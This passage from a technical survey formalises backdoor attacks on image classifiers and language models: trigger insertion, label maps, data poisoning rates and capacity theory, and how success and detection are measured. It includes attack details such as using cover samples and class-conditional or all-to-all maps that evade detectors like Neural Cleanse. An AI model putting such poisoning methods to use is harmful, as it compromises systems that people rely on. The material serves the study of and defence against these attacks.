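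$$\frac{\lVert g(x_j) - g(x_i) \rVert}{\lVert x_j - x_i \rVert} > \varepsilon$$

for every two different images. For a constant pattern the ratio is zero. The condition also matters in practice, because without a corresponding term in the loss function the generator ended up producing one uniform trigger.

They also wanted each trigger to work only on its own image. To test this, they put the trigger for one image into another and checked whether the classifier still gave the correct label. It did for 95.25% of MNIST images, 96.80% of traffic signs and 88.16% of CIFAR-10 images. When images had their own triggers, the classifier gave at least 99.3% of them the target label. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 94.65%, so another image's trigger caused additional errors on about 6.5% of the images. The figures do not show how many of those errors were the target label.

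The attack-success condition assumes that the attacker fixes t before an image x is sampled. If t = g(x), the trigger depends on the image, so there is no single t whose success rate we could measure. We can still apply the condition by calling the generator g the trigger, since the attacker fixes g in advance. T is then a set of functions, and two functions are harder to compare than two blocks of nine pixels. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes drawing a trigger at random for each input. This also gives different images different triggers, but t does not depend on x.

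### Objects in the scene

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) put real objects on people's faces or heads before photographing them, rather than editing a trigger into the images. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and the rest with one of seven everyday objects, such as sunglasses, a bandana or a strip of white tape. They then trained three types of face-recognition network, labelling the photographs that showed one chosen object with a false name. With sunglasses, the attack success rates were 100%, 94% and 100%. With clip-on earrings, they were only 69%, 85% and 58%, and accuracy on clean photographs also fell, which Wenger and colleagues attributed to the networks' low sensitivity to the edges of the face. An attacker who uses real objects therefore cannot choose the mask freely.

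A photograph of someone in sunglasses is not an edited version of a photograph without them. The person has moved, and the light and background may have changed. We can still imagine an insertion function that acts on scenes, by putting glasses on the person before the camera takes the picture, but it isn't a function of the clean image x. The success rate has to use a separate distribution D_t of photographs that contain the object:

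$$\Pr_{(x, y) \sim D_t}\big[f(x) = y^* \,\big|\, y \ne y^*\big].$$

This probability can also be raised or lowered by differences between the photographs in D_t and those in D that are unrelated to the object. An attack can also use both digital and physical insertion. Wenger and colleagues found that a network trained on photographs with the object pasted in digitally also responded to a person wearing the real object.

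Even in training, the attacker may not need to insert anything. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public image collections for objects that often appear alongside others. If there are enough photographs of tables with a pencil on them, an attacker can make the pencil the trigger by relabeling those photographs as "chair", without changing any pixels.

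When the trigger is a physical object, t specifies only a kind of object, such as "green sunglasses" or "red hat". *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for recovering such a description from a compromised network. The correct description was among the method's five best guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) also mentions attacks in which t is the presence of two particular objects in the same image.

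*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines the attack with a test Bd(x), which is 1 if the input has the trigger feature and 0 if not, much like the property P in *BadNets*. An insertion function is only one way of producing inputs that pass the test. The attacker has to apply a pixel pattern or place an object in the scene, but a "semantic" trigger, such as a rare car colour, already occurs in some unmodified inputs, so the attacker can wait for one.

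Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that such inputs must be rare. Suppose that a fraction q of the clean data has the trigger feature but does not belong to the target class. A network that gives the target label to a share 1 − ε₂ of these inputs gets all of that share wrong, so

$$\text{clean accuracy} \le 1 - q\,(1 - \varepsilon_2).$$

With ε₂ = 0.03, using a car colour that occurs in 1% of the images as the trigger lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Using a pair of sunglasses lowers it by 29 points if 30% of the photographs show someone wearing them, and the buyer would reject the network. The all-black corner block from the digit example is the extreme case, with q = 0.9.

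### Which changes count

Definitions usually place two restrictions on A to rule out functions that draw a picture of the target class: the correct label must stay the same, and the change must be small. Either restriction can hold without the other. A bright yellow square on a stop sign is easy to see but leaves it a stop sign, and a few white pixels can close the gaps in a handwritten three and make it an eight. *UNICORN*, by Wang and colleagues, treats the restrictions as equivalent. It says that the trigger must not change the true label, "i.e.", that the inputs with and without the trigger must look similar.

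The label requirement is the one that matters for the definition, but it depends on human judgement, and nobody can check every image by hand. A computer can check a limit on size, though this is only a substitute. For warps, there is also some indirect evidence that the object stays recognisable. Nguyen and Tran trained their networks to ignore random warps other than the attacker's, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with such warps was 93.55%, compared with 94.15% on clean images.

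The families differ too much for one measure of size to suit them all. Take a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels whose left half is white and whose right half is black, and apply one trigger from each of four families:

| Insertion | Pixels changed | Euclidean distance | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: the white "x" in the lower right corner | 5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Blend: an all-white picture with α = 0.1 | 392 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
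| Filter: every brightness multiplied by 0.7 | 392 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Warp: half a pixel sideways | 28 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Suppose that adding twelve white pixels turns a three into an eight. The Euclidean distance between the two images is 3.5, and the largest change to any pixel is 1.0. A limit that admits all four triggers would have to allow 392 changed pixels, a Euclidean distance of 5.9 or a largest change of 1.0, depending on the measure. The redrawn digit is within all three limits, so applying them together would not exclude it either.

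In practice each family has its own limit: the size of the mask for a patch, α for a blend, ε for noise, and the strength of the displacements for a warp. Pang and colleagues require only that the trigger come from a "feasible set", which may restrict its shape, position or pattern. *UNICORN* limits the size of the mask after the conversion by φ and also requires a minimum score on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity between two images. SSIM is closer to what people notice than a sum over pixels, but it still measures appearance, and images from different classes, such as a three and an eight, can look very similar. When the trigger is a real object, there is no clean version of the photograph to measure a distance from, so only the label requirement is left, and the test is whether people can still recognise the person behind the sunglasses.

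## The target label and the all-to-one rule

In the digit example, the attacker wants the network to answer "eight" for every image with the white "x" in its corner, whatever digit the image shows. Other attackers may want only threes to become eights, or every digit to become the next one up, as in one attack by Gu and colleagues. A single target label y* describes the attack on threes only if we also say which digits the trigger should affect. It cannot describe the next-digit attack, because the answer the attacker wants depends on the digit shown.

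### Label maps

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting trojans, defines the attacker's aim as a function φ : Y → Y from labels to labels. When an image with correct label y has the trigger, the network should output φ(y). For any class that the trigger should not affect, φ(y) = y. Each row below gives the values of φ for one attack on the ten digits.

| Attack | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
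|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, target 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All-to-all, next digit up | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| One-to-one, 3 to 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Two-to-one, 3 and 5 to 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In an all-to-one attack, φ is constant, with φ(y) = y* for every y, so y* determines the whole map and (t, A, y*) is a complete specification. For other attacks, the third part must be φ itself. Of the 10¹⁰ maps from ten digits to ten digits, ten are constant, and 90 change one digit to another and keep the other nine fixed.

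The attack-success condition changes accordingly. Let S be the set of source classes, meaning those with φ(y) ≠ y. The condition becomes

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(A(x,t)) = \varphi(y) \,\big|\, y \in S\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon_2.$$

For the all-to-one attack with target 8, S contains the nine other digits, which is the same condition as before. For the shift, S contains all ten digits, so every image is eligible. For the one-to-one attack, only images of threes are eligible, which leaves 1,000 images in a test set with 1,000 of each digit.

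Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, define the same family of attacks by a list of pairs, each with a source class and a different target class. No source class may appear twice, because the network would then have to give the same triggered image two labels.

Some attacks have no label map. In a second attack on traffic signs, Gu and colleagues gave each marked training image a randomly chosen wrong label, because they only wanted the network to misclassify marked signs. The network classified 1.3% of them correctly. Such an attack succeeds when the network outputs any label other than the correct one, so that f(A(x, t)) ≠ y.

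Papers use different names for these attacks. Reese and colleagues call an all-to-one trigger "global", Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) call it "universal" in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, and Fu, Zhang and colleagues call it "class-agnostic" in *FREEEAGLE*. The term "single target attack" is more likely to confuse readers, because Gu and colleagues use it for turning one digit into one other, while Xu and colleagues use it for sending every class to one label.

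### Triggers that work only on some classes

The rewritten condition does not fully capture a one-to-one attack. Suppose the attacker wants threes to become eights, and the network labels every digit with an "x" in its corner "eight". All the triggered threes become eights, so the attack-success condition holds, although the network has an all-to-one trojan. If the trigger is meant to leave the other classes alone, we need a further condition:

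$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(A(x,t)) = y \,\big|\, y \notin S\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon_3.$$

An attack that requires this is class-conditional. The tolerance ε₃ must allow for the errors the trigger would cause even in a clean network.

Training does not produce this behaviour automatically. Suppose the training set includes 600 threes with the "x", all labelled "eight", and no other digits with the "x". A network can match all 600 labels by outputting "eight" whenever the "x" is present, or only when the "x" is on a three. Both rules give the same loss, and the first is probably easier to learn. If we add 600 sevens with the "x" and keep their correct label, the first rule misclassifies all of them.

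Reese and colleagues, who built the TrojAI networks, also put triggers on images from non-source classes and kept the correct labels. They wanted the network to learn the intended change from source to target, and not simply to classify the trigger patch. Fu and colleagues call such images "cover samples" and take them from classes that are neither source nor target. A few cover samples can be enough. In an experiment in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), mislabelled source-class images made up 2% of the training data and cover samples 0.1%. The network gave the target label to 97% of triggered images from the source class and misclassified 12.1% of those from other classes.

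An attacker may want a trigger that works on inputs from every class or only on those from one class. Fu and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system. An attacker who wants to let anyone past the system needs a trigger that works on every face, while one who wants to remain the only user, even if others discover the trigger, would restrict it to their own class.

### Several triggers, places and colours

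The early TrojAI networks classified images of a sign-like object in front of a street scene. The triggers were coloured polygons, some global and others class-conditional. Reese and colleagues put up to four triggers into one network, each with its own source and target class. For instance, one trigger might make the network label class 2 images as class 3, while another made it label class 5 images as class 1. They could have used more triggers, but the risk of unintended misclassifications grows with the number of triggers.

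A network with several triggers must satisfy a specification for each one: (t₁, A, φ₁), (t₂, A, φ₂) and so on. Each specification has its own success rate, but they all share the same clean-accuracy condition. In the programme's "one-to-two" mapping, a red polygon might turn class 2 into class 3 and a blue one might turn it into class 4. This mapping needs two specifications because a single map can't give φ(2) two values. The polygons must look different enough for the network to distinguish them, and neither specification determines the output for an image that contains both.

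A network can hold many all-to-one triggers, each with a different target label. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that networks for handwritten digits and for 43 classes of traffic sign could hold one trigger for every label without losing clean accuracy. In a network that recognised 1,283 people, the triggers' average success rate fell once more than 15.6% of the labels, or about 200, had their own trigger. Several triggers can also share a target label. They implanted nine triggers with the same target label in one traffic-sign network, each a white square in a different position, and all nine had success rates above 90%.

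Some TrojAI triggers worked only in one place, such as the bottom left of the foreground object, or only in one colour. These restrictions leave φ unchanged and affect another part of the specification. If the place matters, the network should output φ(y) for A(x, t) but y for A′(x, t), where A′ puts the same polygon somewhere else. If the colour matters, it should output φ(y) for a red polygon and y for a blue one. Reese and colleagues often put incorrect or non-working triggers on clean classes during training, so that a polygon alone would not indicate the target label.

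### What a constant map makes easier

When φ is constant, the output the attacker wants does not depend on the input's correct label y. The requirement is f(A(x, t)) = y*, and y only determines which images are eligible. The network therefore only has to recognise the trigger, whereas for the shift it also has to recognise the digit.

We can make this exact. The shift is reversible, so we can define a digit classifier h that adds the trigger to an image, runs the network and shifts the answer back:

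$$h(x) = \varphi^{-1}\big(f(A(x,t))\big).$$

Then h(x) = y exactly when f(A(x, t)) = φ(y), so the attack's success rate equals the accuracy of h. That rate cannot exceed the accuracy of the best possible classifier on the triggered digits. An all-to-one attack has no such limit and can succeed even on an illegible digit.

The results of Gu and colleagues fit this argument. Their shifting attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images, close to the network's 0.48% error on clean ones. Nines had the highest error in both cases, at 0.99%. Their attacks that turned one digit into one other, and so had a single target label, failed far less often.

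The difference matters more for harder images. Xiang and colleagues tried patch-based all-to-all attacks on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, and most failed. According to *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), attacks with several target classes have received less attention because of their low success rates.

A constant map also helps the defender. If the trigger works on every class, a defender can pool images from all of them and search for one small pattern that makes the network classify nearly all the images as "eight", then repeat the search for the other labels. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang and colleagues, is based on this property and takes K searches for K labels.

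The pooled search can miss other maps. Suppose the defender tests the label "eight" on equal numbers of the nine other digits. If the attack only turns threes into eights, even the attacker's own trigger changes just one image in nine to "eight". The same is true of the shift, which turns only sevens into eights. To find these triggers, the defender can search with images of one class at a time, which takes K(K − 1) searches, one for each pair of source and target. The defender doesn't need to go through all 10¹⁰ maps, because any map that changes at least one class includes at least one of these pairs.

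For ten digits, the number of searches rises from 10 to 90, but for networks with many classes the searches take too long to be practical. Shen and colleagues report that *Neural Cleanse* could not finish scanning a TrojAI network with 23 classes (506 pairs) in 15 hours. For a network trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, it took more than 55 hours to look for all-to-one triggers alone. If each pair took as long as each label did, the 999,000 pairs would take more than six years. Shen and colleagues reduced the computation by dividing the searches into short rounds and continuing mainly with the most promising pairs.

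Searching by pairs also causes more false alarms, because a small pattern can often change one class into a similar one in a clean network. When Xiang and colleagues looked only for unusually small patterns among all the pairs, they flagged all ten of their clean CIFAR-10 networks. Their full method also checks whether a pattern found for one pair works for others, as it should if the pairs share a trigger. This method flagged only one of the ten.

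### What the usual case leaves out

All-to-one attacks are also simpler to report. The aim can be specified with one label, and one success rate usually summarises the result well because the source class matters little. For the shift, an average success rate of 90% could mean 90% for every digit, or complete failure on one digit and complete success on the other nine. In 2019, Xu and colleagues described the single target as the most common behaviour, and *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* says most research still concentrates on it.

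The best-known example of a trojan, which makes a network classify a marked stop sign as a speed limit sign, was not an all-to-one attack. Gu and colleagues relabeled only marked stop signs and reported the success rate only for those signs. That rate does not show whether the network would also have classified a marked warning sign as a speed limit sign.

Good results on all-to-one attacks are weak evidence of how well a detector handles other maps. Xiang and colleagues tested several detectors on all-to-one attacks and on all-to-all attacks with randomly chosen pairings. On traffic signs, *Neural Cleanse* detected 85% of the all-to-one trojans and 35% of the all-to-all ones. On CIFAR-10 it detected 55% and 30%, but it also flagged 40% of the clean networks, a higher rate than for the all-to-all trojans. MNTD, which Xu and colleagues had designed to make no assumptions about the attack,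 detected none of the all-to-all trojans on either dataset. The method of Xiang and colleagues detected all of them on traffic signs and 95% on CIFAR-10.

One-to-one attacks can also be harder to detect than all-to-one attacks. In a comparison by Popovic and colleagues, who took most of the figures from Fu and colleagues, *Neural Cleanse* detected 83% of all-to-one patch trojans in MNIST networks but only 23% of one-to-one patch trojans. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) also found that attacks with one or several source classes were consistently harder to detect than all-to-one attacks with similar amounts of poisoned data.

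Detectors can overcome this if designed to. Popovic and colleagues searched with images from one source class at a time and perfectly separated networks with all-to-all warping trojans from clean ones. Still, all-to-all attacks tend to need separate treatment. For example, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (May 2026) tested 700 all-to-all networks as a separate benchmark, using a variant of its detector.

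## The data distribution and how success is measured

Both conditions on a trojaned network are probabilities that depend on D, the distribution of clean inputs and their correct labels. The network must behave normally on images drawn from D, and the attacker also inserts the trigger into images drawn from D, which produces a second distribution, of triggered inputs. Researchers have only a finite sample from D, so the accuracies and success rates they report are estimates, and they don't all calculate them the same way.

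### Clean inputs and triggered inputs

To draw a triggered input, we draw a pair (x, y) from D, compute A(x, t) and keep the label y. The resulting pairs have a distribution D_t, from which we compute the ASR as we did with the photographs of people wearing sunglasses. In that case, researchers had to take new photographs to collect triggered inputs. Here D, A and t determine D_t, so a tester who has clean test images and knows the trigger needs no other data. The tester can also compare the network's outputs for each triggered image and its clean version.

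The pairs in D_t have correct labels, but the attacker's training examples have the label y*. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines separate distributions for original data, triggered inputs with correct labels and triggered inputs with changed labels. In its theoretical example, the trojaned network makes few errors when scored against the changed labels, but is wrong at least half the time when scored against the correct ones.

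Liu and colleagues used printed fours as triggers and had no insertion function. They called the distribution that the user expects "legitimate" and drew their triggers from a separate, "illegitimate" one. Their success rate is the probability that f(x) = y* when x is drawn from G, the distribution of printed fours, so it is measured without samples from D. They trained each network on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed fours, and tested it on 10,000 handwritten digits and 152 printed fours. They kept the distributions apart because triggers from the legitimate one would lower clean accuracy and show up in ordinary testing. But the difference between the distributions also helps a defender detect the triggers. Decision trees trained only on handwritten digits flagged 99.8% of the printed fours as anomalies, along with 12.2% of the handwritten digits.

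A success rate on G can be hard to interpret when a trigger's true label is also the target label. The triggers were printed fours, and one of the ten networks had "four" as its target label. A clean network would presumably label many printed fours "four" too, so success on them is poor evidence of a trojan in that network. The attack-success condition would exclude all of that network's triggers, because y = y*, but the average activation rate of 99.2% includes the network.

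### Poisoned training data as a mixture

Let D_t* be the distribution of triggered inputs with the label y*. A poisoned training set is then a sample from the mixture

$$P = (1 - \rho)\,D + \rho\,D_t^*,$$

where ρ is the poisoning rate. For each training example, we can imagine tossing a coin that comes up heads with probability ρ. On tails we draw an ordinary example from D, and on heads we draw a clean input, insert the trigger and label the result y*. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, use this definition for classifiers with two labels and a trigger that is a fixed vector added to the input. They insert the trigger into inputs of both classes, while the attacker of Manoj and Blum uses only inputs that do not already have the target label.

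The value of ρ depends on whether the attacker adds examples or replaces them. Adding 6,000 triggered images to 60,000 clean ones gives ρ = 6,000/66,000, or 9.1%, while replacing 6,000 of the 60,000 gives 10%.

We can ask what the best possible classifier for P would do. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x in clean data and p_t(x) its probability in triggered data. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) derives the probability that x has the target label in the poisoned data:

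$$\Pr_P[y^* \mid x] = \frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,\Pr_D[y^* \mid x] + \rho\,p_t(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\,p_t(x)}.$$

If x never occurs in clean data, p(x) is zero and the fraction equals 1, however small ρ is. A classifier that fits the poisoned data perfectly therefore has the trojan. If x does occur in clean data, always with some other label, the target label is more probable only when ρp_t(x) is greater than (1 − ρ)p(x). At a poisoning rate of 10%, x must be more than 9 times as common in triggered data as in clean data, and at 1% more than 99 times. An attacker whose trigger resembles natural variation therefore needs more poisoned examples than one whose trigger brightens a corner that is always dark in clean images.

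The mixture also shows why researchers measure the two kinds of error separately. If e₁ is the network's error rate on clean data and e₂ its failure rate on triggered data, its error rate on P is

$$e = (1-\rho)\,e_1 + \rho\,e_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_1 \le \frac{e}{1-\rho} \quad\text{and}\quad e_2 \le \frac{e}{\rho}.$$

If ρ and e are both 1%, the clean error rate is at most 1.01%, but the attack could fail on every triggered image. Good performance on poisoned data therefore nearly guarantees clean accuracy but guarantees little about the attack. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) bounds clean error using the same kind of factor, 1/(1 − k/n), when k of n training examples are poisoned. For one poisoned example in 60,000, the factor is 1.00002.

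Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned network's expected losses on clean and triggered data both shrink at least as fast, up to a constant factor, as a clean network's loss on clean data. They average over possible training sets, so their definition applies to a method of poisoning data and not, like the clean-accuracy and attack-success conditions, to one trained network.

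### Where clean data put no probability

A classifier's outputs on inputs that never occur in D don't affect its clean accuracy. Manoj and Blum used this observation to develop a theory of when poisoning can work, starting with linear classifiers.

Let each input be a vector of d numbers, and suppose that all clean data lie in a subspace V with s dimensions, where s is less than d. MNIST images are an example if nine corner pixels are always 0, because they then lie in a subspace with at most 775 of the 784 dimensions. The classifier returns +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score w · x, where w is its vector of weights. Let v be a vector of length 1 at right angles to V, so that v · x = 0 for every clean x, and change the weights from w to w + cv. On a clean input the score is

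$$(w + cv)\cdot x = w \cdot x + c\,(v \cdot x) = w \cdot x,$$

so no clean prediction changes. If the trigger adds ηv to the input, the score is

$$(w + cv)\cdot(x + \eta v) = w\cdot(x + \eta v) + c\,(v\cdot x) + c\eta\,(v \cdot v) = w\cdot(x+\eta v) + c\eta.$$

The new weights raise the score of every triggered input by cη. If the old scores of triggered inputs all lie between −5 and 5, any cη above 5 makes the classifier return +1 for all of them. The earlier example, sign(x₁ + 2x₂), is the case v = (0, 1), c = 2 and η = 1.

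Only the product cη matters, so a trigger with η = 0.1 works as well as one with η = 1 if c is ten times larger. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the trigger can be arbitrarily small when the clean data lie in a subspace. Real data may only come close to lying in one. If clean inputs vary along v with a standard deviation of 0.01 and c = 12, the added weights change clean scores by about 0.12, while a trigger with η = 0.5 raises scores by 6. The attack still reduces accuracy very little, but it would reduce it more if the trigger were no larger than the natural variation. Wang and colleagues also found that, for a given size, the best trigger points in the direction in which clean data thin out fastest.

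The attacker may not need to know where the clean data lie, because a random direction is mostly at right angles to V when V has few of the space's dimensions. If V has 10 dimensions out of 1,000, the part of a random unit vector inside V has an average squared length of 10/1,000, so its length is about a tenth. Manoj and Blum proved that a random direction is a working trigger with high probability if d is large enough compared with s and the classes are well separated.

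A learner can resist small triggers by limiting the size of the weights. Suppose the learner must give every example labelled +1 a score of at least 1 and every example labelled −1 a score of at most −1, using a weight vector no longer than 1/γ. If the trigger moves an input by at most γ, the scores of the clean and triggered versions differ by at most (1/γ) × γ = 1. But the attacker has given the two versions opposite labels, which requires a difference of at least 2. No permitted weights fit both, so the training loss stays above zero, and a learner who expected it to reach zero knows something is wrong. Manoj and Blum proved a version of this for random samples of clean and poisoned data. In their result, γ is the margin, which is the largest distance a linear classifier can keep between the clean data and its boundary.

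For other classifiers, they defined a quantity called memorization capacity. Let H be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from, and let h* be a member of H that is always right. Take k sets of inputs, X₁, …, X_k, none of which overlap. There are 2ᵏ ways to assign +1 or −1 to each set. The learner can memorise the sets on top of h* if, for every assignment, H contains a classifier that

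- gives every input in each X_i the label assigned to that set, and
- agrees with h* with probability 1 on inputs from D.

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. For a trojan, the attacker must also be able to produce the sets. Each set is the result of using one permitted insertion function to add the trigger to every input from D that does not have the target label.

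Manoj and Blum proved that if the capacity for these sets is at least 1, an attacker can implant a trojan by data poisoning, and that if it is 0, no attack meets their criteria. A capacity of k allows k trojans at once. They assume the learner minimises its training error. The attacker needs more poisoned examples as H becomes more complex and as the permitted failure rate shrinks, but the number needed doesn't depend on the number of clean examples. The poisoning rate can therefore be tiny if the clean dataset is large.

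In the linear setting above, the capacity is at least d − s, the number of dimensions that clean data leave unused. The capacity is 0 if the data fill a solid convex region and the learner chooses among linear classifiers with boundaries through the origin. Two such classifiers that disagree anywhere in the region disagree on a part of it with positive volume, and D gives that part positive probability. More flexible classifiers can have positive capacity even if D covers the whole input space. For example, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 can flip its output at a single point by changing sign twice, and that point has probability zero under a uniform distribution.

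A capacity of 0 does not guarantee protection, because the definition of capacity requires perfect agreement with h* on clean data, while the clean-accuracy condition allows a small loss. An attacker might still use a feature that occurs in 1% of clean images. Manoj and Blum worked out the capacity only for simple families of classifiers, not for deep networks.

### Counting successes

Researchers estimate the ASR by inserting the trigger into test images and counting how many the network assigns to the target class. The result depends on whether they include images that already belong to that class. In the digit example, suppose the test set has 1,000 images of each digit. The trojaned network labels 8,820 of the 9,000 triggered non-eights as "eight", while a clean network does so for only nine. Both networks label all 1,000 triggered eights correctly.

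| Network | Non-eights labelled "eight" | Rate without true eights | Rate with true eights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 8,820 of 9,000 | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Clean | 9 of 9,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% |

The true eights account for nearly all of the clean network's 10.1%, and published baselines show the same effect. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, by Abad and colleagues, reports that triggers tested on clean networks had success rates of about 10% on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 1% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 0.5% on TinyImageNet (200 classes). The paper describes these rates as close to random chance, but a clean network doesn't guess at random. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks had an accuracy of 79.04%. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would give the target label to about 2.3% of the images outside the target class. The same calculation gives 0.5% for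 CIFAR-100 and 0.2% for TinyImageNet. The reported baselines fit better if the count includes images from the target class, since a network tested on balanced data gives each of K labels to roughly 1/K of the images.

This affects how we read the results of defences. Abad and colleagues report that the repair method BAN reduced the original triggers' success rates on CIFAR-10 to "near-random" levels of 8–21%. If a tenth of the test images belonged to the target class, a rate of 21% means that the model still assigned the target label to at least (0.21 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 12%, of the other images.

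*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* also restricts the count, but to inputs that the trojaned network classified correctly before the trigger was added. If the clean network in the table had already mistaken all nine images for eights without the trigger, this rule would lower its rate from 0.1% to zero. But the eligible images now depend on the network, so two networks may be tested on different images. The broken classifier that always answers "eight" gets no non-eights right, so if we also exclude the true eights, no images remain and its success rate is 0/0.

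### Sampling error and repeated training

If a network's true success rate is p and we test it on n independently drawn images, the standard deviation of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For p = 0.98 and 9,000 images, the standard error is 0.15 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually be between 97.7% and 98.3%. For 100 images it is 1.4 points. At the 95% confidence level, 98 successes out of 100 are compatible with true rates from about 93% to 99.8%, which is too wide to tell whether the network passes a threshold of 97%. Small samples are even less useful for measuring a clean network's baseline. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test on 100 images will find no such errors about 90% of the time.

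When comparing clean accuracy, it helps to test both networks on the same images, because the two accuracies alone are not enough to judge whether the difference is due to chance. In the earlier example, the clean network made 50 errors on 10,000 images and the trojaned one made 65. If the trojaned network repeated all 50 errors and added 15 of its own, the clean network was right on all 15 images where the two differed, which would be very unlikely by chance. If they made errors on entirely different images, the clean network was right on 65 of the 115 images where they differed and the trojaned one on 50, a split that chance could easily produce.

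With few images, the measured rate also moves in coarse steps, which makes it hard to search for a trigger by gradual improvement. Popovic and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute. Let δ(x) be the probability that the network gives to the attacker's label on the triggered image, minus the highest probability it gives to any other label. For b clean test images, they calculate

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}.$$

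With λ = 10, a near miss with δ = −0.1 counts as 0.27 and a narrow success with δ = 0.1 counts as 0.73, while the ordinary rate counts them as 0 and 1. For a well-chosen λ, the two measures had a correlation of 0.9998.

None of this accounts for differences between training runs. In *SoK*, Abad and colleagues ran ten independent trials of each defence against the BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the success rate varied widely for more than half of them. They recommend repeating experiments and reporting the spread as well as the average. Testing one network on more images would not reduce this variation.

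### What evaluations report

A low attack success rate after a defence is useful only if the network still classifies clean inputs accurately. Yet in *SoK*, Abad and colleagues found that many papers on defences did not report clean accuracy. Papers at AI conferences reported an attack success rate for about 65% of the defences and clean accuracy for 48%. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%.

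Their experiments show why both matter. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-100, a defence called AIBD reduced the average success rate to 0.0% but left a clean accuracy of only 3.5%. With no poisoning, it left a clean accuracy of 3.6%. They also measured how much each defence's success rate varied between datasets, and three defences scored close to the ideal of zero. On ImageNet, however, two of these reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing and the third failed completely. They recommend also testing every defence on clean networks and reporting the accuracy that remains.

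Reese and colleagues combined the two measures into one score for methods that try to remove trojans, called Fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

A defence that destroys the network now scores near zero. But the score still depends on whether we include inputs that truly belong to the target class. If a repair makes the trojaned digit network behave like the clean one, with no loss of accuracy, its Fidelity is 0.999 when we exclude the true eights and 0.90 when we include them.

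Attacks with the same name can also have very different success rates. Nguyen and Tran reported at least 98.78% for their warping attack on four datasets. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues got between 53.9% and 86.8% for an attack of the same name, probably in part because they used ordinary training on poisoned data. Only four of their 24 combinations of dataset, architecture and attack exceeded 97%, and all four used BadNets patches.

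### Trojans that often fail

A network with a success rate of 60% satisfies the specification only if the tolerance ε₂ is large enough. An attacker may not need a high success rate. At 30%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time, though repeated photographs of the same sign may all fail for the same reason. Reese and colleagues also point out that attacks with lower success rates need fewer poisoned examples. They describe a competition in which one image classifier had 16 trojans. The eight whose triggers were everyday objects, such as a fork or a chair, had success rates of only 17.6% to 42.8%.

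Researchers usually test detectors on networks whose trojans have high success rates, so the TrojAI team tested them on networks with lower rates. The team measured detection by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The networks were language models, so the results may not apply to image networks.

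In one round, the models answered questions about a text. The official test included a trojaned model only if it scored above 0.75 on triggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team took rejected models that still worked well on clean data but mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered inputs, and ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on them. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. In a later round with larger language models, the official test required a success rate above 95% for every trigger. The team found 12 models that fell short for all their triggers, and tried the four best detectors on them, which had all scored 1.0 on the official test. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, but a detector with a perfect score on strong trojans can clearly still do poorly on weaker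 ones.

### When the data in use differ from D

A network's clean accuracy and success rate are specific to a data distribution. If the users' data come from another distribution D′, both can change even though the network stays the same.

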